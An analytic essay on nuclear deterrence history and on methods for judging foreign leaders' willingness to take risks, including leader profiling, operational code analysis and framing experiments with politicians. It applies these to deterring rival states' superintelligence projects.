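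Some of the evidence about Chinese leaders' attitudes was poor. In March 1963 the CIA reported a claim, apparently from a Soviet official, that they thought the survivors of a nuclear war could build a new world. Mao had said something similar in Moscow, but the Soviets were now quarrelling with China and had reason to make it look dangerous. In a draft estimate that July, intelligence analysts expected China to behave rationally but did not rule out "radical new external courses". Richard Ewing, a State Department official, wanted the caveat removed. He complained that the analysts had included it so that they could later say they had given a warning.

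Robert Johnson concluded in a State Department study that American policy towards China needed no change. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), he expected a nuclear China to probe its opponents' defences, fight small border wars and support revolutionaries, much as it already did. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and has never used a nuclear weapon in war. Its attack on Soviet troops in 1969 was close to what Johnson had predicted.

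This record counts heavily against the alarmists, but it doesn't prove that American threats restrained Mao. He may have wanted the bomb only to keep stronger countries from bullying China. Gavin argues in *Blasts from the Past* that the Bush administration ignored this history, although China in 1964 had been a more terrifying threat than any later rogue state.

### The argument over Saddam Hussein

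Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had worked on Iraq in the Clinton administration, made one of the most influential cases for invading Iraq. Pollack (2002), in *Why Iraq Can’t Be Deterred*, accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted to live, but called him "unintentionally suicidal" because he repeatedly took enormous risks without recognising them. In 1974 Saddam attacked Iraq's Kurds, believing that Iran would not defend them. Iran sent troops, and he had to give up territory to avoid an invasion. In 1980 he attacked Iran, expecting its new government to collapse, and began a war that nearly destroyed his own government. In 1991 he stayed in Kuwait and faced a far stronger army.

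Mearsheimer and Walt (2002), in *Can Saddam Be Contained?*, replied that Saddam Hussein had started only two wars against neighbours in about thirty years, each time when Iraq was vulnerable and its target looked weak. Iran had been trying to overthrow him before he attacked it. Kuwait was pumping more oil than it had agreed to, which lowered the price of Iraq's oil, and it refused to cancel Iraq's debts. Shortly before he invaded Kuwait, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told him that Washington had no opinion on Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait. Mearsheimer and Walt concluded that the United States had never tried to deter the invasion. They argued that Saddam heeded American threats when they were clear, as when he held back his chemical weapons in 1991.

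Both sides cited a 1994 crisis in which Iraqi troops massed near Kuwait, then withdrew after the United Nations issued a warning and the United States sent reinforcements. Mearsheimer and Walt counted this as successful deterrence. Pollack (2003), in *A Last Chance to Stop Iraq*, counted it as one of five adventures that nearly destroyed Saddam. They were describing different stages of the crisis. The American forces already in the region did not stop Saddam from moving his troops, but a specific warning, backed by more forces, made him pull them back. Threats can restrain such a leader, but there is another chance for a mistake each time he tests them.

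Pollack also disputed the account of Kuwait. He said Saddam thought the United States would very likely fight, but expected it to send light forces that his Republican Guard could destroy. He cited remarks by Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, and how quickly the Guard had prepared defences along Kuwait's borders and against landings from the sea and air. If he was right, a clearer American threat might not have prevented the invasion.

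Pollack disagreed most with Mearsheimer and Walt about a nuclear-armed Iraq. He thought Saddam would expect a bomb to frighten the United States into letting him attack his neighbours. Mearsheimer and Walt thought Saddam could not blackmail countries under American protection, because carrying out the threat would bring his own destruction. They also doubted that he would give a bomb to terrorists, since he would lose control of it and could still suffer retaliation.

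American troops invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no such arsenal. *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* (Pollack, 2004) examined why the estimates had been so wrong. Before the war, Pollack had suggested that any other leader would do everything he could to prove that he had no hidden weapons. He took Saddam's evasiveness as further evidence of recklessness, but Saddam had no stockpile to reveal, so in this case the Americans had misread him too.

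### What Iraq's own records showed

The invaders captured millions of pages of records and many recordings of Saddam's meetings. This material gives considerable support to Pollack's account of Saddam's judgement. At an event summarised in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), the researcher Kevin Woods said that Saddam demanded raw intelligence and interpreted it himself. The historian Amatzia Baram said that Saddam told his leadership council about the invasion of Kuwait only four hours before it began, and later thought his army could fight the Americans to a standstill.

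The records also support Pollack on why Saddam wanted the bomb. In meetings from 1978 and 1979, quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011), he said that Israel could halt any Arab attack by threatening to use nuclear weapons. If Iraq had them too, he thought, neither side would dare use them, and the larger Arab armies could win back land in a long conventional war. Brands and Palkki conclude in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) that his interest in nuclear weapons was mainly offensive.

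Yet this plan depended on deterrence. Saddam expected Israeli nuclear threats to stop Arab armies that had no bomb, and he said he would not use an Iraqi bomb unless Israel attacked civilian targets. The records therefore support both Pollack's fear that a nuclear Iraq would launch conventional attacks and Mearsheimer and Walt's view that Saddam understood the danger of nuclear retaliation.

Their best example of successful deterrence, Saddam's restraint in 1991, now looks less clear. David Palkki said at the same event that Saddam had thought the United States might use nuclear weapons even if he held back, and that no single threat explained his restraint. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, goes further, giving American and Israeli deterrence only a minimal role. But *Iraq versus the United States*, a study of the same records, treats American nuclear weapons as a real influence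 on Iraqi decisions.

According to *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023), Saddam invaded largely out of fear. He thought the Soviet decline would leave the United States unchecked for about five years, and that it would use that time to weaken his regime. By the summer of 1990 he had decided that Kuwait's oil production was part of an American-led plot to damage Iraq's economy before an Israeli attack. Some of the evidence is inconclusive. For example, his private remark that the battle was "broader than Kuwait" comes from after the invasion, when he had reason to justify it. But he had been warning of American and Israeli plans since late 1989.

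Such a fear can make deterrence fail even when the threat is clear. Suppose Saddam valued Kuwait at 0.3 and the loss of his regime at −1, and believed that invading would bring a 60% chance of being overthrown. If he saw only a 10% chance of being overthrown when he held back, invading would add 0.5 to his expected loss, more than Kuwait was worth to him, so he should stay out. If he already saw a 50% chance, invading would add only 0.1, and he should go ahead. The American threat is equally believable in both cases, but in the second he expects restraint to protect him much less.

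### Leaders who attack because they feel they must

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in the 1980s that this problem was common. Deterrence theory, they said, assumes that leaders attack when they see an opportunity. In the cases they studied, leaders more often attacked because they felt they had to, usually in response to weakness abroad or trouble at home. Once leaders believe they have no choice, they tend to convince themselves that the plan will work and to ignore warnings that it won't, while subordinates notice what their leaders want to hear and tell them that.

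Their example is Egypt, which had lost the Sinai peninsula to Israel in 1967. In 1969 it began a limited war along the Suez Canal, expecting Israel to accept a long exchange of fire because escalating would lead to more deaths. But Israel had always tried to avoid long wars, and it responded by bombing deep inside Egypt. In 1973 Egypt's leaders judged Israel's strength more accurately and expected heavy losses. They attacked anyway because they found the occupation and the pressure at home intolerable.

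Lebow and Stein also thought threats could provoke the behaviour they were meant to prevent. In October 1961 a US official publicly described American nuclear superiority, partly to make Khrushchev less aggressive over Berlin. The Soviets learned from the speech that the Americans knew how weak the Soviet missile force was, and this may have encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. At a conference in 1987, three well-connected Soviets said that he had also wanted to protect Cuba and to be treated as an equal. They did not mention the speech itself, so its influence on him is only inferred.

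Defenders of rational deterrence objected that Lebow and Stein had studied mostly cases where deterrence had failed. If eight of ten leaders who attacked were desperate, that would suggest desperation was a cause only if leaders who held back were desperate less often. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett tried to avoid this problem by comparing successes with failures, but Lebow and Stein disputed many of the cases Huth and Russett had counted. A success is hard to identify because a leader who does nothing may never have intended to attack.

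Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal added that the theory is meant to predict what leaders do, regardless of how they reach their decisions. It can also account for desperation by giving the status quo a very low value. The 1973 war fits the theory well. Egypt's leaders expected to suffer, but planned a limited advance and hoped that other countries would impose a ceasefire before Israel could reverse it. Israel's strength did not prevent the attack, but it kept Egypt's plans modest. Lebow and Stein replied that an analyst who can add honour or domestic politics to the calculation afterwards can explain almost any decision. Their warning is fair, and the 1969 war fits their account better, since Egypt misjudged what Israel would do.

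### North Korea since 2006

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006 and five more by September 2017. In March 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. International investigators blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. That November, North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. When South Korea held a firing exercise there a month later, the North threatened a devastating response, then announced that the exercise was not worth reacting to. In 2017 North Korean operatives killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother with a nerve agent at an airport in Malaysia.

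North Korea was attacking South Korean targets long before it had nuclear weapons. Its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968, and its agents bombed a South Korean delegation in Burma in 1983 and destroyed an airliner with 115 people aboard in 1987. Since its first nuclear test in 2006, the regime has carried out limited attacks but has neither invaded the South nor used a nuclear weapon. This is strong evidence against the idea that its leaders ignore the threat of retaliation, and it is what one would expect if they know roughly how far they can go.

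A North Korean law from September 2022 sets out when the country might use nuclear weapons first. The conditions include a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on its leadership or nuclear command, and an attack that its leaders judge to be imminent. If an enemy endangers the command system, the law calls for an automatic nuclear strike.

Kim could rationally want such a law to deter a foreign government from trying to kill him before he could order a strike, since his death would not prevent one. The danger is that North Korean officers might misinterpret a missile or a computer failure. The law also covers severe attacks on important strategic sites. A great power with similar rules might treat sabotage of a military data centre as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

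### Using a weapon and building one

The argument about Iran has been similar. In *Deterrence Misapplied*, Kagan asked whether a government with Iran's structure could be contained if it had nuclear weapons. Graham (2012), in *To Deter or Not to Deter*, compared the alarm about Iran with the alarm about China in the 1960s. Even if threats would stop a government from using a bomb, they might not stop it from building one or starting smaller conflicts.

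Deterrence has worked best against nuclear use, while its record against lesser aggression is mixed. Gavin (2020) points out in *How Dangerous?* that eight more countries have built nuclear weapons since the United States used them in 1945, and none has used one in war. But China attacked Soviet troops after it had the bomb, and Pakistan sent soldiers into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons.

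Threats have been least effective at stopping hostile governments from building nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Saddam later revived the programme, and after the 1991 war inspectors judged it less than two years from a bomb. Defeat and years of inspections ended the programme. North Korea built its bomb despite sanctions and American warnings. Even Mearsheimer and Walt conceded that only conquering and permanently occupying Iraq could guarantee that it never got a nuclear weapon.

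Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that, despite these failures, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people once expected. American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, but both countries depended on the United States for protection and had much to lose. Enemies of the United States had less to lose, and an American threat gave them another reason to want the bomb.

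Acquiring a bomb is also harder to punish than using one. Some of the steps towards a bomb look like civilian research, and a rival may have to start a war to stop them even though they have not yet hurt anyone. Once the bomb is ready, the rival's threats become much less believable.

Building dangerous AI resembles acquiring nuclear weapons in most of these ways. The work is gradual, much of it has civilian uses, and a leader who fears foreign enemies may hope it will protect him. Threats that would prevent a nuclear attack may therefore fail to prevent a large training run. But large data centres are hard to hide, so sabotage might delay an AI project more reliably than it delayed Saddam's nuclear weapons programme.

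A rival might also be more determined to stop an AI project than the United States was to stop China's nuclear program in 1964. President Lyndon Johnson could accept a Chinese bomb because the United States could still deter its use. Rivals could not count on deterring a finished superintelligence or its owner in the same way, so they would have more reason to carry out their threats.

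## Judging a foreign leader's appetite for risk from a distance

Most of the American officials who argued about Mao and Saddam Hussein had never met them. Psychologists and political scientists have developed several ways to assess leaders they cannot interview, using the leaders' life stories, speeches and past decisions. The political scientist Fred Greenstein suggested in 1969 that a leader's personality matters most when the leader holds a powerful position, the situation is ambiguous and there is no clear precedent. A decision to build superintelligence would meet all three conditions, so anyone trying to deter it would want to know how willing the other side's leader is to take risks.

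### The CIA's psychiatrist

In 1965 the CIA hired a psychiatrist, Jerrold Post, to start a programme for assessing foreign leaders. In *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, Post (2003) recalls that he soon found his clinical training was not enough, because psychiatrists learn to diagnose mental illness and most leaders are psychologically normal. He thought a severely ill person could not stay in power for long.

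His unit therefore wrote life histories. Its analysts looked for events that had shaped a leader and for patterns in the leader's conduct, then used them to predict how the leader would negotiate or behave in a crisis. The best-known examples are the profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat that the unit prepared for the 1978 Camp David peace talks.

After leaving the CIA, Post presented a profile of Saddam Hussein to two congressional committees during the Gulf crisis. He described Saddam as a calculating politician, not a madman, who had boundless ambition, little conscience and a poor understanding of the world outside Iraq. He thought Saddam would reverse course, as he had before, if he could keep his power and reputation, but would be extremely dangerous if cornered.

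Saddam's decision to stay in Kuwait is consistent with the profile, because he may have seen no way to leave that would save his reputation, but a withdrawal would have fit it equally well. Both sides in the later argument about whether he could be deterred could have accepted most of the profile. Clinical profiles can help a negotiator decide how to phrase an offer, but their accuracy is hard to measure because they rarely include probabilities and governments keep most of them secret.

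### Life stories as statistics

In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis compared many leaders instead of studying one closely. They recorded about 50 facts about each of more than 2,400 leaders who held power between 1875 and 2004, such as whether they had lost their parents, fought in a war or joined a rebellion, and compared these facts with the leaders' later use of force. *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, Serwer's (2016) review of the book, lists the experiences that were associated with starting wars: seizing power in a coup, having been a rebel, and having served in the military without seeing combat. Older leaders were also more likely to start wars, especially in democracies.

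Horowitz and Stam turned the results into an index of risk-taking from 0 to 100. In an interview in Virginia Magazine's *Fight or Flight*, Stam said that Ronald Reagan was among the ten most risk-acceptant leaders since 1870, and that John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev also scored very high. José Figueres, the Costa Rican president who abolished his country's army, scored fairly high too. Stam argued that offering nuclear disarmament, as Reagan did, or giving up an army is also a gamble. If he is right, a rival cannot tell from a high score whether to expect an attack or a peace offer.

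Serwer also doubts some of the underlying data. The researchers relied on a list of wars that attributes the start of the Bosnian war to the Croatian leader Franjo Tudjman and assigns little blame to Slobodan Milošević of Serbia.

Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, used the same biographies to estimate how hawkish each leader was. They borrowed a method from educational testing, which infers a student's ability from the questions the student gets right. Here the "questions" are facts about a leader's past. The probability that leader i has characteristic j is

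1 / (1 + exp[−βj × (θi − αj)])

θi is the leader's willingness to use force, αj is the level of willingness at which a leader has an even chance of having the characteristic, and βj measures how sharply the characteristic separates hawks from doves. In the version that performed best, θ runs from −0.74 to 2.00. Military service has an α of 0.94 and a β of almost 1, so the most hawkish leader would have about a 74% chance of having served and the most dovish about 16%. To fix the direction of the scale, Carter and Smith told the model to expect Hitler at one end and the Dalai Lama at the other.

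Carter and Smith describe the measure as combining experience, politics and psychology, but it depends mostly on experience. According to their appendix, psychological scores were available for only 42 of the 2,965 leaders. Adding politics and psychology to the eleven biographical facts, most of them military, improved the predictions only slightly.

The measure does predict conflict. *Leaders and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports a test that controlled for each country's borders, major-power status and time since it last started a conflict. The chance of starting an international conflict in a given year rose from about 3% for the most dovish leader to about 6% for the most hawkish. The difference is meaningful over thousands of leaders, but even the most hawkish one would start no conflict in about 94 years out of 100. Bill Clinton has the lowest score in the data, and he bombed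 both Iraq and Serbia.

The measure may also work less well for today's leaders. Stam says that about 40% of leaders in the data had served in the military, but that the share has since fallen to about 6%. A scale based mostly on military careers will give similar scores to nearly all leaders who never served.

### What a leader's verbs can show

Two established methods score leaders on what they say. Margaret Hermann, a political psychologist who advised Post's unit, developed one of them, leadership trait analysis. It measures seven traits: need for power, belief in one's ability to control events, self-confidence, conceptual complexity, distrust of others, bias towards one's own group, and focus on tasks over relationships. To score conceptual complexity, the analyst compares how often a leader uses words such as "possibly" with how often they use words such as "absolutely". Hermann prefers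 interviews to speeches because leaders have less time to prepare their answers. None of the seven traits is an attitude to risk, so an analyst has to infer it, for instance from a strong need for power combined with a strong belief in one's control over events.

Operational code analysis is a method for identifying a leader's beliefs about how politics works and how best to act in it. It began with studies of the Bolsheviks for the American government after the Second World War, and a group led by Stephen Walker later made it quantitative. Dyson and Parent (2017), in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, applied it to more than a million words that Vladimir Putin spoke about foreign policy between 2000 and 2016.

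A sentence of Putin's about Chechnya shows how the coding works: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The subject, "we", is the speaker's own side. The verb describes a hostile deed, not just hostile words, so it counts as a punishment and scores −3 on a scale from −3 to +3, where +3 is a reward. The target is "the bandits", so the sentence goes into the file on terrorism and Chechnya. Software repeats this for every suitable sentence and combines the results into indices.

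| Index | Putin, 2000–2016 | Eleven mainstream leaders | Five "rogue" leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees others as friendly (−1 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Favours cooperation (−1 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Sees own side as in control (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| "Risk orientation" (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Dyson and Parent concluded that Putin's beliefs were mostly mainstream, apart from extreme hostility towards terrorists and an unusual concern with control.

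The name of the index in the last row could mislead a deterrence planner. The index sorts a leader's descriptions of his own side's actions into six kinds (rewarding, promising, appealing, opposing, threatening and punishing) and measures how unevenly they are spread. A leader who mentions all six equally scores 0, and one who always mentions the same kind scores 1. The sentence about bandits, taken alone, therefore scores 1, "risk acceptant", as would "We support the peace plan". Putin's score is high partly because 57% of his descriptions were appeals or expressions of support. The rogue leaders, who include Saddam Hussein and Fidel Castro, score almost the same as the mainstream ones.

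Lanko (2013), in *'Stakes are High in the Middle East'*, points out that the standard index of risk acceptance cannot capture a calculated gamble with a low chance of success and a very valuable prize, the kind that matters most here. Using the index, he found that George W. Bush, who invaded Iraq, was less accepting of risk in the Middle East than in Europe or the Americas.

Language models could make the coding much better. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* that the models locate policy positions in political texts better than experts do. Sorting actions into categories is closer to what operational code analysis requires. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) tested four small open models on sentences describing political events. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect,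 they scored 0.55 to 0.67 with fifteen categories, including "threaten", "coerce" and "yield", and 0.77 to 0.85 on a simpler task with two categories. Puschmann and Meyer (2026), in *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, likewise found that performance depended heavily on the task's complexity. Today's leading models are far more capable than the four small ones and would probably do better.

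Researchers have also begun to use language models to code personality. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) re-examines a study in which Birkenmaier and Lechner measured German politicians' traits from speeches, social media posts and interviews. Birkenmaier and Lechner compared several methods and relied on the one model that best matched human coders. That is reasonable if the human coders were right about the trait. But nobody has a set of leaders whose attitudes to catastrophic risk are correctly labelled, so a model's ratings of those attitudes can't be checked against one.

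### Translators, speechwriters and poses

Accurate coding is of limited use if the words are not the leader's own. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) cites research that found significant differences between Donald Trump's written messages and his spontaneous language. Dyson and Parent found a smaller difference for Putin, who sounded slightly more cooperative in prepared remarks, probably because these included ceremonial welcomes for foreign visitors.

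For years, the standard automated schemes worked only on English text, according to *Forum*, a collection of five reports on coding leaders' speech in other languages. Dyson and Parent took their text from the Kremlin's English website, so they partly measured the word choice of the Kremlin's translators. Language models that read Russian or Chinese directly should largely remove this problem.

Leaders can misrepresent their appetite for risk. Nixon wanted his enemies to think he was reckless, while a leader planning a surprise has good reason to sound calm. Dyson and Parent cite research that supports using public statements as a guide to beliefs, including a comparison of Saddam Hussein's public and private speech. But a leader can be sincere about most subjects and lie about the one that matters. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, for example, Moscow repeatedly denied that it would.

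Leaders also change in office, which a measure based on their early lives cannot capture. Their speech can reveal the change, but perhaps too late. Dyson and Parent found that Putin's language about NATO, the United States and Ukraine became markedly more hostile only after Russia intervened in Ukraine in February 2014. Thiers, in *The psychology of war*, compared their results with two speeches Putin gave just before the 2022 invasion and found a drastic change. Putin now saw a hostile world in which he had less control, and he favoured threats and punishment. Some of the contrast was inevitable, because Thiers was comparing two speeches about Ukraine in a crisis with sixteen years of speech on every foreign policy topic. By the time of the two speeches, Russia had also massed its army on the border, which was a clearer warning.

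### Two leaders who did what experts thought they wouldn't

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies advised President Kennedy that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They reasoned that doing so would break with Soviet practice and show a much greater willingness to take risks than Moscow had shown. By then the first missiles had already arrived. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office responsible for the estimate, later explained that his analysts could not believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake.

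Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied this error in 1974. As Levy (2008) recounts in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, they concluded that the Americans thought putting missiles in Cuba was too dangerous for Khrushchev to try, while the Soviets thought they could calculate and control the danger. They did not think the Americans had underestimated how much he wanted the missiles there. In nearly all of their eleven cases of failed deterrence, George and Smoke found that the challenger had tried to satisfy himself before acting that he could control the risk. An AI programme that advances in small steps makes it easier for a leader to believe the same.

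Analysts made a similar mistake sixty years later. Many believed Putin was unlikely to invade Ukraine because it would be a strategic miscalculation, according to The Strategist's *Inside the minds of power*. They were largely right that it was a miscalculation, but he invaded anyway. France's military chief said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Putin.

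American and British officials predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine from intelligence about Russian plans and troop movements, but they expected Kyiv to fall within days, as Putin apparently did. If he expected a quick victory with few losses, his decision to invade is better evidence of the information he had than of his appetite for risk. Inferring motives from choices is often difficult for this reason, and a personality profile does not remove the difficulty.

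*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines which evidence governments use to judge an enemy's intentions, drawing on British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions and on what they already believed. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Intelligence services concentrated instead on military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to count. Both groups paid less attention than many theorists expect to actions that a government with different intentions would be reluctant to take.

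If the same habits persist, intelligence agencies will count a rival's chips and data centres, while presidents will trust their impressions from summit meetings. But a government might build the same data centres whether it is frightened or wants supremacy, and Chamberlain's misjudgment of Hitler shows how badly a personal impression can mislead.

### Why no one can supply the number

None of these methods can identify the highest risk of catastrophe a particular leader would accept, such as 30% but not 40%. Carter and Smith's scores rank leaders by their willingness to use force, and the 3% and 6% are chances of starting a conflict in a year, not risks of ruin that anyone accepted. Converting such scores into thresholds would require records of how leaders with different scores responded to known risks of catastrophe, and no such records exist. A failed coup or a rival's breakthrough could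 also shift a leader's threshold even if their personality stayed the same.

Leaders who would take an extreme gamble are hard to pick out if their base rate, meaning their share of all leaders, is low. Nobody knows that share or the error rates of profiling methods, but invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose that 5 leaders in 100 would accept a 50% chance of catastrophe in exchange for supremacy, and that a method correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 20% of the others. It would flag 4 reckless leaders and 19 others, so a flagged leader would have only a 17% chance of being reckless. If a second method with the same error rates also flagged that leader, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, the chance would rise to 46%. But methods based on the same speeches are likely to make the same mistakes.

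Profiles of leaders are more useful for deciding which possibilities to prepare for than for deciding which one is true. A possibility with a 17% chance of being true may justify precautions, even though it is a poor reason to start a war.

### Planning for two possible opponents

In *Deterring or Coercing Opponents in Crisis* (1991), Paul Davis and John Arquilla of RAND proposed a way to judge a foreign leader's appetite for risk from a distance, with Saddam Hussein as the main example. Analysts write down at least two models of the opponent that fit the known facts. For each model, they list the opponent's options as he would see them, with the likely, best and worst outcome of each. They then consider how the opponent would respond to various moves under each model, and look for moves that are acceptable whichever model is right.

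In one model, Saddam Hussein was a pragmatist who advanced in small steps, while in the other he was more ambitious and more willing to take risks. A mild American statement in July 1990 might have been harmless if the first model was right, but if the second was right, he could have taken it as permission to invade Kuwait.

The same approach could apply to a rival leader who has begun a suspicious AI project but promises to stop. The leader may be racing mainly out of fear or seeking supremacy. The values below, also invented, show how good each response would be for the other state.

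| Response | Leader is frightened | Leader wants supremacy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the promise | 8 | −50 |
| Insist on mutual inspections and prepare sabotage | 6 | −5 |
| Sabotage the project at once | −20 | 0 |

The middle response has the highest expected value whenever the chance that the leader is merely frightened lies between about 16% and 96%, although it would never be the best choice if the state knew which leader it faced. The state can therefore choose it without a precise profile, as long as it has good reason to think the chance falls within that range.

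The method fails if both models rest on the same mistaken assumption. Before 2022, an analyst could have compared a cautious Putin with a bold one while assuming that both knew how heavy the losses from an invasion would be. At least one model should therefore describe a leader who has been badly misinformed. For AI, this could be a leader whose engineers have promised that they can always switch the system off.

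Kennedy had something like a second model in 1962. John McCone, the CIA director, disagreed with his analysts and suspected that the anti-aircraft missiles arriving in Cuba were there to protect nuclear ones. That September, officials cut back spy flights over western Cuba for fear of losing a plane. Acting on McCone's suspicion would have meant risking a plane, but it might have revealed the nuclear missiles before a U-2 photographed them on 14 October.

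## Experiments and wargames with politicians, officials and officers

Leaders never face the same choice twice, so historians struggle to tell how much of a gamble came from the leader and how much from the situation. Researchers can separate the two by giving many people the same choice and changing one detail. Several hundred members of parliament have taken part in such experiments, and American officials and officers have played wargames since the early Cold War. The politicians gambled to avoid losses about as readily as other people do. In the wargames, the officials usually but not always refused to use nuclear weapons.

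### Members of parliament and a deadly disease

Tversky and Kahneman devised the standard test in 1981. Participants choose between two programmes to fight a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Some read that programme A will save 200 people, while programme B has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people will die, while under B there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Both programmes lead to 400 deaths on average.

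In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave this choice to serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives the estimated shares of politicians and citizens who chose the gamble, based on samples of 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens from those countries.

| | Programmes described by lives saved | Programmes described by deaths |
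|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% |

The change of wording shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35. When the programmes were described in terms of deaths, four in five politicians accepted a two-in-three chance of the worst outcome to avoid a certain loss two-thirds that size.

Politicians also gambled more than citizens under both descriptions, by five and nine points, but there were so few politicians that these gaps could easily be chance. The Israeli sample had only 29 members, and the effect of the wording there was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

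The psychologist David Mandel has objected that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme look better than the researchers intended. If so, part of the switch is a sensible response to unclear wording.

The gamble in the test is also mild compared with the choice about AI. Its worst outcome is only one and a half times as bad as the sure loss. Prospect theory predicts that a leader will be more willing to gamble than a risk-neutral one only when that ratio is below about four. Losing control of a superintelligence would probably be more than four times as bad as holding back, so politicians who gambled with 600 hypothetical lives might be cautious about a much larger disaster.

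### Do politicians gamble more than other people?

Two other experiments suggest that politicians are somewhat steadier about risk than comparison groups. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2016) tested Dutch members of parliament on choices with real rewards and on hypothetical political decisions. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but less than other people did. The Dutch lower house has only 150 members, so any sample of them is small. *How politicians make decisions under risk* also reports that politicians violated expected utility theory, but that they were less cautious about gains and less willing to gamble over losses than students were.

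Different comparison groups may explain some of the disagreement. Sheffer and colleagues compared politicians with representative samples of citizens, while the Dutch study compared them with students. Both findings could be true if politicians gamble a little more than the average citizen and a little less than the average student.

Linde and Vis also found that votes mattered more than policy in setting the politicians' reference point. A democratic leader might therefore see an AI project as a loss because voters expected to win the race, even if the country's security had not changed. A dictator might instead judge gains and losses by the loyalty of the army or the ruling party, but the experiment included no dictators.

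Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on elites (such as politicians, civil servants and military officers) and on other people. After he corrected for the number of tests, only 19 of 162 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference between the groups.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result survived many checks but might mean less than it seems. Many of the experiments had no detectable effect on either elites or the public, so they could not reveal a difference in how the two groups respond. After removing unsuitable comparisons, they found only 30 in which the experiment significantly affected elites. Elites and the public responded differently in 19 of those. That figure probably exaggerates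 the gap, because choosing cases where a small elite sample reacted strongly also selects cases where it did so by chance.

Elites and the public seem to differ less on well-known psychological biases, such as the effect of describing outcomes as losses, than on other measures. Guntermann and Lenz's figures imply that, before correcting for the number of tests, the two groups differed in 5 of 24 comparisons involving such biases and in 27 of 66 others. High office does not seem to protect people from framing effects, so researchers can learn something about how politicians react to losses from the much larger body of experiments on ordinary people, though probably less about politicians' views on particular policies.

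### How experience might shift the threshold

In *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor reviewed research on people with long experience in politics, business and other fields. They concluded that experienced elites are less averse to losses and better at anticipating an opponent's moves, but more prone to overconfidence. According to *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* by Vis and Stolwijk, the Dutch politicians in Linde and Vis's data were less inclined than students to overweight very small probabilities and underweight very large ones.

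These differences do not simply make a leader more cautious. The table returns to the leader for whom holding back lies halfway between supremacy and catastrophe. It shows how the accepted-risk threshold changes when we remove uneven probability weighting from the 1992 formulas, and then loss aversion as well.

| Reference point | 1992 formulas | Probabilities taken at face value | No loss aversion either |
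|---|---|---|---|
| Supremacy | 64% | 54% | 54% |
| The leader's position if they hold back | 21% | 31% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 29% | 46% | 46% |

Real politicians would fall somewhere between the columns, since the studies found that their biases were weaker but still present. Experience should make a leader who already feels cheated of supremacy a little less reckless, but a comfortable leader considerably bolder, because loss aversion was the main thing holding the comfortable leader back. Experience brings both closer to the risk-neutral threshold of 50%, which is not a safe level of risk for the rest of the world.

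Experience may also help little with a new technology. Hafner-Burton and colleagues describe experiments in which world-class players of the board game Go easily beat novices at Go but only slightly outperformed them at a similar game on the same board. Even a leader with thirty years of experience in trade disputes and border crises has no experience managing a superintelligence, and may bring more of their overconfidence than their skill to the task.

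In *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*, Hafner-Burton describes experiments with more than 100 senior Americans, including members of Congress, trade negotiators and company executives. In one game, each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a set fraction of the average won. If the fraction is two-thirds, a player who expects the others to average 50 should pick 33, and a player who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22. The elites reasoned through more of these steps than college students did. They were also more patient on average when choosing between $100 within thirty days and a larger sum within sixty, although both groups varied a great deal.

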